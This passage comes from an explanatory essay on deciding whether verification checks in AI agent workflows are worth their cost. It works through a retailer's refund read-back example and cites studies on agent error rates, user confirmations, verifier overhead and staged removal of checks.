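*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, accepts the logic of Deming's formula but notes that the cost of letting a defect through is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The retailer, however, only needs to know whether a lost refund costs more than $48.

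### Checks that cover for each other

Suppose another team at the retailer runs a second read-back with the same detection rate and running cost, and the two checks miss errors independently. Together they catch 99% of failed refunds. The table leaves out false alarms.

| Read-backs running | Expected loss per refund | Running cost per refund | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $0.002 | $0.04 | $4,200 |
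| One | $0.02 | $0.02 | $4,000 |
| None | $0.20 | $0 | $20,000 |

While both checks run, each costs $0.02 per refund and prevents only $0.018 of loss that the other would miss, so dropping one saves a net $200 a month. But each team that looks at its own log will find about 4.5 failures a month that only its read-back caught. Catching them saves $1,800, and running the check costs $2,000. Both teams could correctly conclude that their check is not worth running while the other remains. If both then remove their checks, expected loss rises from $0.002 to $0.20 per refund.

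The retailer can avoid this by giving one person responsibility for all the checks on a fault and recalculating the value of the remaining checks after each removal. Once one read-back is removed, the other prevents $18,000 in losses a month.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar rule for agents that pass work to one another. A stronger check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the product of the loss from an error, the error rate in the incoming work, and the extra share of errors it catches. They also adjust for work that the next agent would have spoiled anyway. They warn that the rule holds only while that error rate stays fixed, and removing checks earlier in the chain changes it.

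Suppose each agent in a long chain introduces an error into 2% of its work, and its check catches 90% of the errors it receives. The share of work with an error settles at about 2.2%. If one agent drops its check, the share in its output rises to about 4.2%. If ten agents in a row drop theirs, about 20% of the last one's output contains an error. Evaluating each check with the others still in place would miss most of that increase.

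Anand and Singh also consider a check that uses few resources but relies on the same tool as the agent, so it gets worse when the tool does. As the tool becomes more likely to be faulty, the best choice can change from this check to an independent one, or to no check if the independent one uses too many resources. Their results come from a mathematical model and simulations with invented parameters, so they don't measure how common such problems are.

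Checks that share a weakness, such as two that reread the same outdated record, together catch fewer errors than their separate detection rates suggest. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a step designed to challenge answers that several runs agreed on still accepted some that every run had got wrong.

### Asking the user and being noticed

A confirmation's detection rate depends on how often the agent asks and how often the user then notices the mistake. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an early agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, shows why the two need to be measured separately.

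OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors, 8 of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other 5 were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

- It sent an email to the wrong person.
- It wrongly removed labels from large numbers of emails, in two cases.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
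- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI says in its system card that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. If confirmations stopped 90% of errors at that rate, users would have to notice about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about. The system card does not show how the 90% was calculated, and the 92% measures only how often the agent asked.

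The table shows how the result depends on the user, assuming that each serious error costs $50 and that confirmations take 10 cents' worth of the user's time per task. Both figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the 8 minor errors.

| Mistakes users notice when asked | Serious errors stopped per 100 tasks | Loss prevented per task | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4.5 of 5 | $2.25 | 1 in 450 |
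| 50% | 2.3 of 5 | $1.15 | 1 in 230 |
| 13.6% | 0.6 of 5 | $0.31 | 1 in 63 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. Operator's users might do better, since they know whom they meant to email. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which eight people reviewed agents' work on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. They missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, but they knew that finding errors was part of the study.

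At Operator's error rate, the confirmation is worth 10 cents even in the last row, but it would let through more than four of the five serious errors, so OpenAI would need another safeguard. For a newer agent that makes a serious error in 1 task in 100, the confirmation would be worth its cost if users noticed half of the mistakes, but not if they noticed 13.6%.

The wording of the request may also limit what users can notice. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator tells the user that it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them, then asks whether to proceed. If it had selected the wrong emails, it might have sent the same message.

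### Counting the costs fairly

Leaving out a check's drawbacks makes it more likely that a check that should be removed will be kept. One drawback is delay, which can be large. In Xu's crash tests, the version with all the safeguards ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. If the refund read-back makes each customer wait one second, the total is about 28 hours a month. At $20 an hour, that adds $560 to the monthly cost, which is not enough to change the decision.

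Some checks save time overall. Zhou and colleagues modelled the time users spend confirming an agent's work, finding errors, correcting them and waiting for the agent to redo steps. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents with planted errors. Confirming at points chosen by the model took 13.54% less time than confirming only at the end, because people found mistakes before the agent had built on them. The model also leaves some steps unconfirmed. In one five-step example, after the user approves step 3, it skips step 4 and schedules the next confirmation after step 5, even though each of those steps has a 15% chance of failure.

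False alarms can cost more than running the check. At $10 each, they would cancel the read-back's benefit if they occurred on 1.6% of refunds. A language-model judge with a false alarm rate of 2% would raise about 2,000 false alarms a month, costing $20,000, to prevent at most $20,000 of losses. *HALLMARK* (2026) similarly concludes that when false citations are rare, language models that look for them are worth using only in a narrow range of cases, such as when people review the flags afterwards. These models also cost about a hundred times as much as simple rule-based tools.

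A check can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent responds to a false alarm by sending the refund again, and the retailer loses $100 each time. The 15 false alarms would then cost $1,500 a month instead of $150. The developers should include such errors when they calculate *a*.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) study these costs most directly in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with and without having the model plan each step and then review its proposed action. Runs with both planning and review used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as runs without them.

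At best, the reviewer stopped 94% of the actions that broke a rule. But agents with a reviewer completed at most 5.3% of tasks without a violation, and in most settings fewer than 5%. They seldom recovered after a block. The block rate also overstates how well the reviewer worked, because if an agent keeps trying, a single forbidden action that gets through is enough to cause a violation.

When a block leaves a task unfinished, the comparison should include the cost of having a person complete it. The study's own figures may not apply to current agents, because both models completed fewer than 30% of tasks even without a reviewer, and more capable models may recover better. The extra tokens also include planning, so they overstate how many tokens checking alone uses. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, notes that the finding rests on this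 one study and needs independent replication.

### When average loss is not enough

The net-value formula treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A company that could not survive losing $1 million should not treat them as equal. Suppose a check costs $24,000 a year, the same as the read-back, and always prevents a fault that would cost the retailer $5 million and put it out of business. If the fault would occur once in 400 million tasks, it would have a 0.3% chance of occurring each year, for an average annual loss of $15,000. The check fails the break-even test because it costs more than that, but the retailer might still reasonably pay for it, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

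In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in multi-step agents. Their system gives the whole workflow one risk budget, and each risky step uses up part of it. They tested it against deliberate attacks, not ordinary mistakes, but a shared budget is also useful for deciding which checks to remove. If the retailer accepts at most 10 lost refunds a month and now has 5, it could remove one check that prevents 4 more, but not also a second check that prevents a different 4.

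Some losses are hard to price. A medication reminder on the wrong date may do no harm, or it may put someone in hospital. Developers can still calculate the break-even value, which is how large the loss would have to be to justify the cost of the check. For a check costing 10 cents a task, it is about $22,000 per harmful reminder, using Operator's figures and assuming that users notice half of the mistakes and 1 task in 100,000 leads to a harmful reminder. This counts only the benefit of preventing those reminders. That amount is low for an injury, so the check would be worth keeping. If reasonable estimates of the loss fall on both sides of the break-even value, the formula can't show whether to keep the check, and whoever is responsible for the harm has to decide.

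The retailer's accounts may also leave out customers' losses. If a refund fails silently and the customer never notices, the retailer keeps the customer's money and the failure looks like a gain. The loss in the formula has to include what customers lose, even if they never complain. The law may also require some checks, such as verifying a person's identity, regardless of their financial benefit.

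### Options short of removal

**A check can be limited to risky actions.** An average loss can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose 80% of refunds are small and cost $20 each when they fail, while the other 20% cost $1,920 each. The average is still $400. On the small refunds, the read-back prevents $720 of loss a month but costs $1,720, including false alarms. On the large ones, it prevents $17,280 and costs $430. The retailer can save $1,000 a month by using the read-back only for large refunds. This applies Deming's rule to each group separately.

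There is some evidence that selective checking works for agents. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a small model scored each action a programming agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model chose among them. On 500 tasks, this raised one agent's success rate from 75.5% to 77.2% and another's from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 1.09 and 1.13 times the cost. The agents generated alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. When they did so at every step and judged the results themselves, the cost was 3.4 and 4.0 times as high and success barely changed. Both gains are under 2 percentage points, and the costs exclude the small model.

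An agent also has to recognise which actions are risky. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked for confirmation in 91% of relevant cases overall, but in 99.9% to 100% of cases involving payments, permissions or high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate. Like the Operator figure, these results don't measure whether users notice mistakes.

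The retailer could replace the check with a cheaper automatic one, comparing its log with the card company's settlement file and repairing any failed refund a few days late. Suppose the comparison costs $200 a month, finds every failure and reduces the loss from each to $30.

| Checks | Running costs and false alarms | Remaining losses | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back only | $2,150 | $2,000 | $4,150 |
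| Settlement comparison only | $200 | $1,500 | $1,700 |
| Both | $2,350 | $150 | $2,500 |

On these figures, the retailer should replace the read-back, even though it saves almost $16,000 a month compared with having no check. This conclusion depends on customers accepting a late refund. For a cancelled flight, a delay of several days could be too long.

Checking only a sample gives little protection. Reading back 5% of refunds prevents only 5% of the losses that a full read-back would prevent. In Baudin's example, a supplier has delivered 3 defective parts in a million, and the factory receives 1,000 parts a day. To halve the risk that a day's delivery contains an undetected defect, the factory would have to inspect 510 of the 1,000 parts.

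Sampling is more useful as a warning after the retailer has removed a check. If failures returned to 1 in 2,000, a 5% sample would catch about two a month, with a roughly 90% chance of catching at least one. The sample would cost $100 a month, and the retailer doesn't need it if it already uses the settlement file.

**The developers can withdraw the check in stages.** To test whether the read-back itself is keeping failures rare, they can remove it from a random 10% of refunds for a month, then from half. In just under two months, they would have 54,000 refunds without a read-back.

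They should write down a stopping rule before they start, such as restoring the read-back everywhere after the first lost refund. If the fault rate were still 1 in 2,000 and the settlement file took three days to arrive, they would lose one or two refunds on average before they could react, costing about $600. If they had removed the read-back from all refunds at once, they would have lost about six, costing $2,400.

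The rule will sometimes restore a check that is no longer needed. Even if the true rate had fallen to 1 in 200,000, the trial would still have about a 24% chance of losing at least one refund. If that happened, the developers could investigate the failure and run another trial. They should not use this method for errors that could do irreversible harm.

### A worksheet

The worksheet below contains the retailer's figures. Anyone proposing to remove a check could fill in the same rows and give the source of each number.

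| Question | Refund read-back |
|---|---|
| What fault does the check guard against? | The tool reports success but stores no refund |
| How often does the fault occur? | 1 in 2,000 refunds, from the settlement file |
| What share does the check catch in time? | 90%, from the log and injected faults |
| What does one uncaught error cost, including harm to others? | $400, the least certain figure |
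| What do running the check and waiting for it cost? | $2,000 a month, plus about $560 for delay |
| What do false alarms and new errors cost? | $150 a month |
| What is the net value? | About $15,300 a month |
| Which uncertain figure could reverse the decision? | The loss, if it is below about $60 |
| Which other checks cover this fault, and will they stay? | None at present |
| Could one failure be ruinous or irreversible? | No |
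| Is there a cheaper way to prevent the loss? | Possibly the settlement comparison |
| What is the decision, and when should someone review it? | Keep the read-back while testing the comparison, and review after any change to the payment tool |
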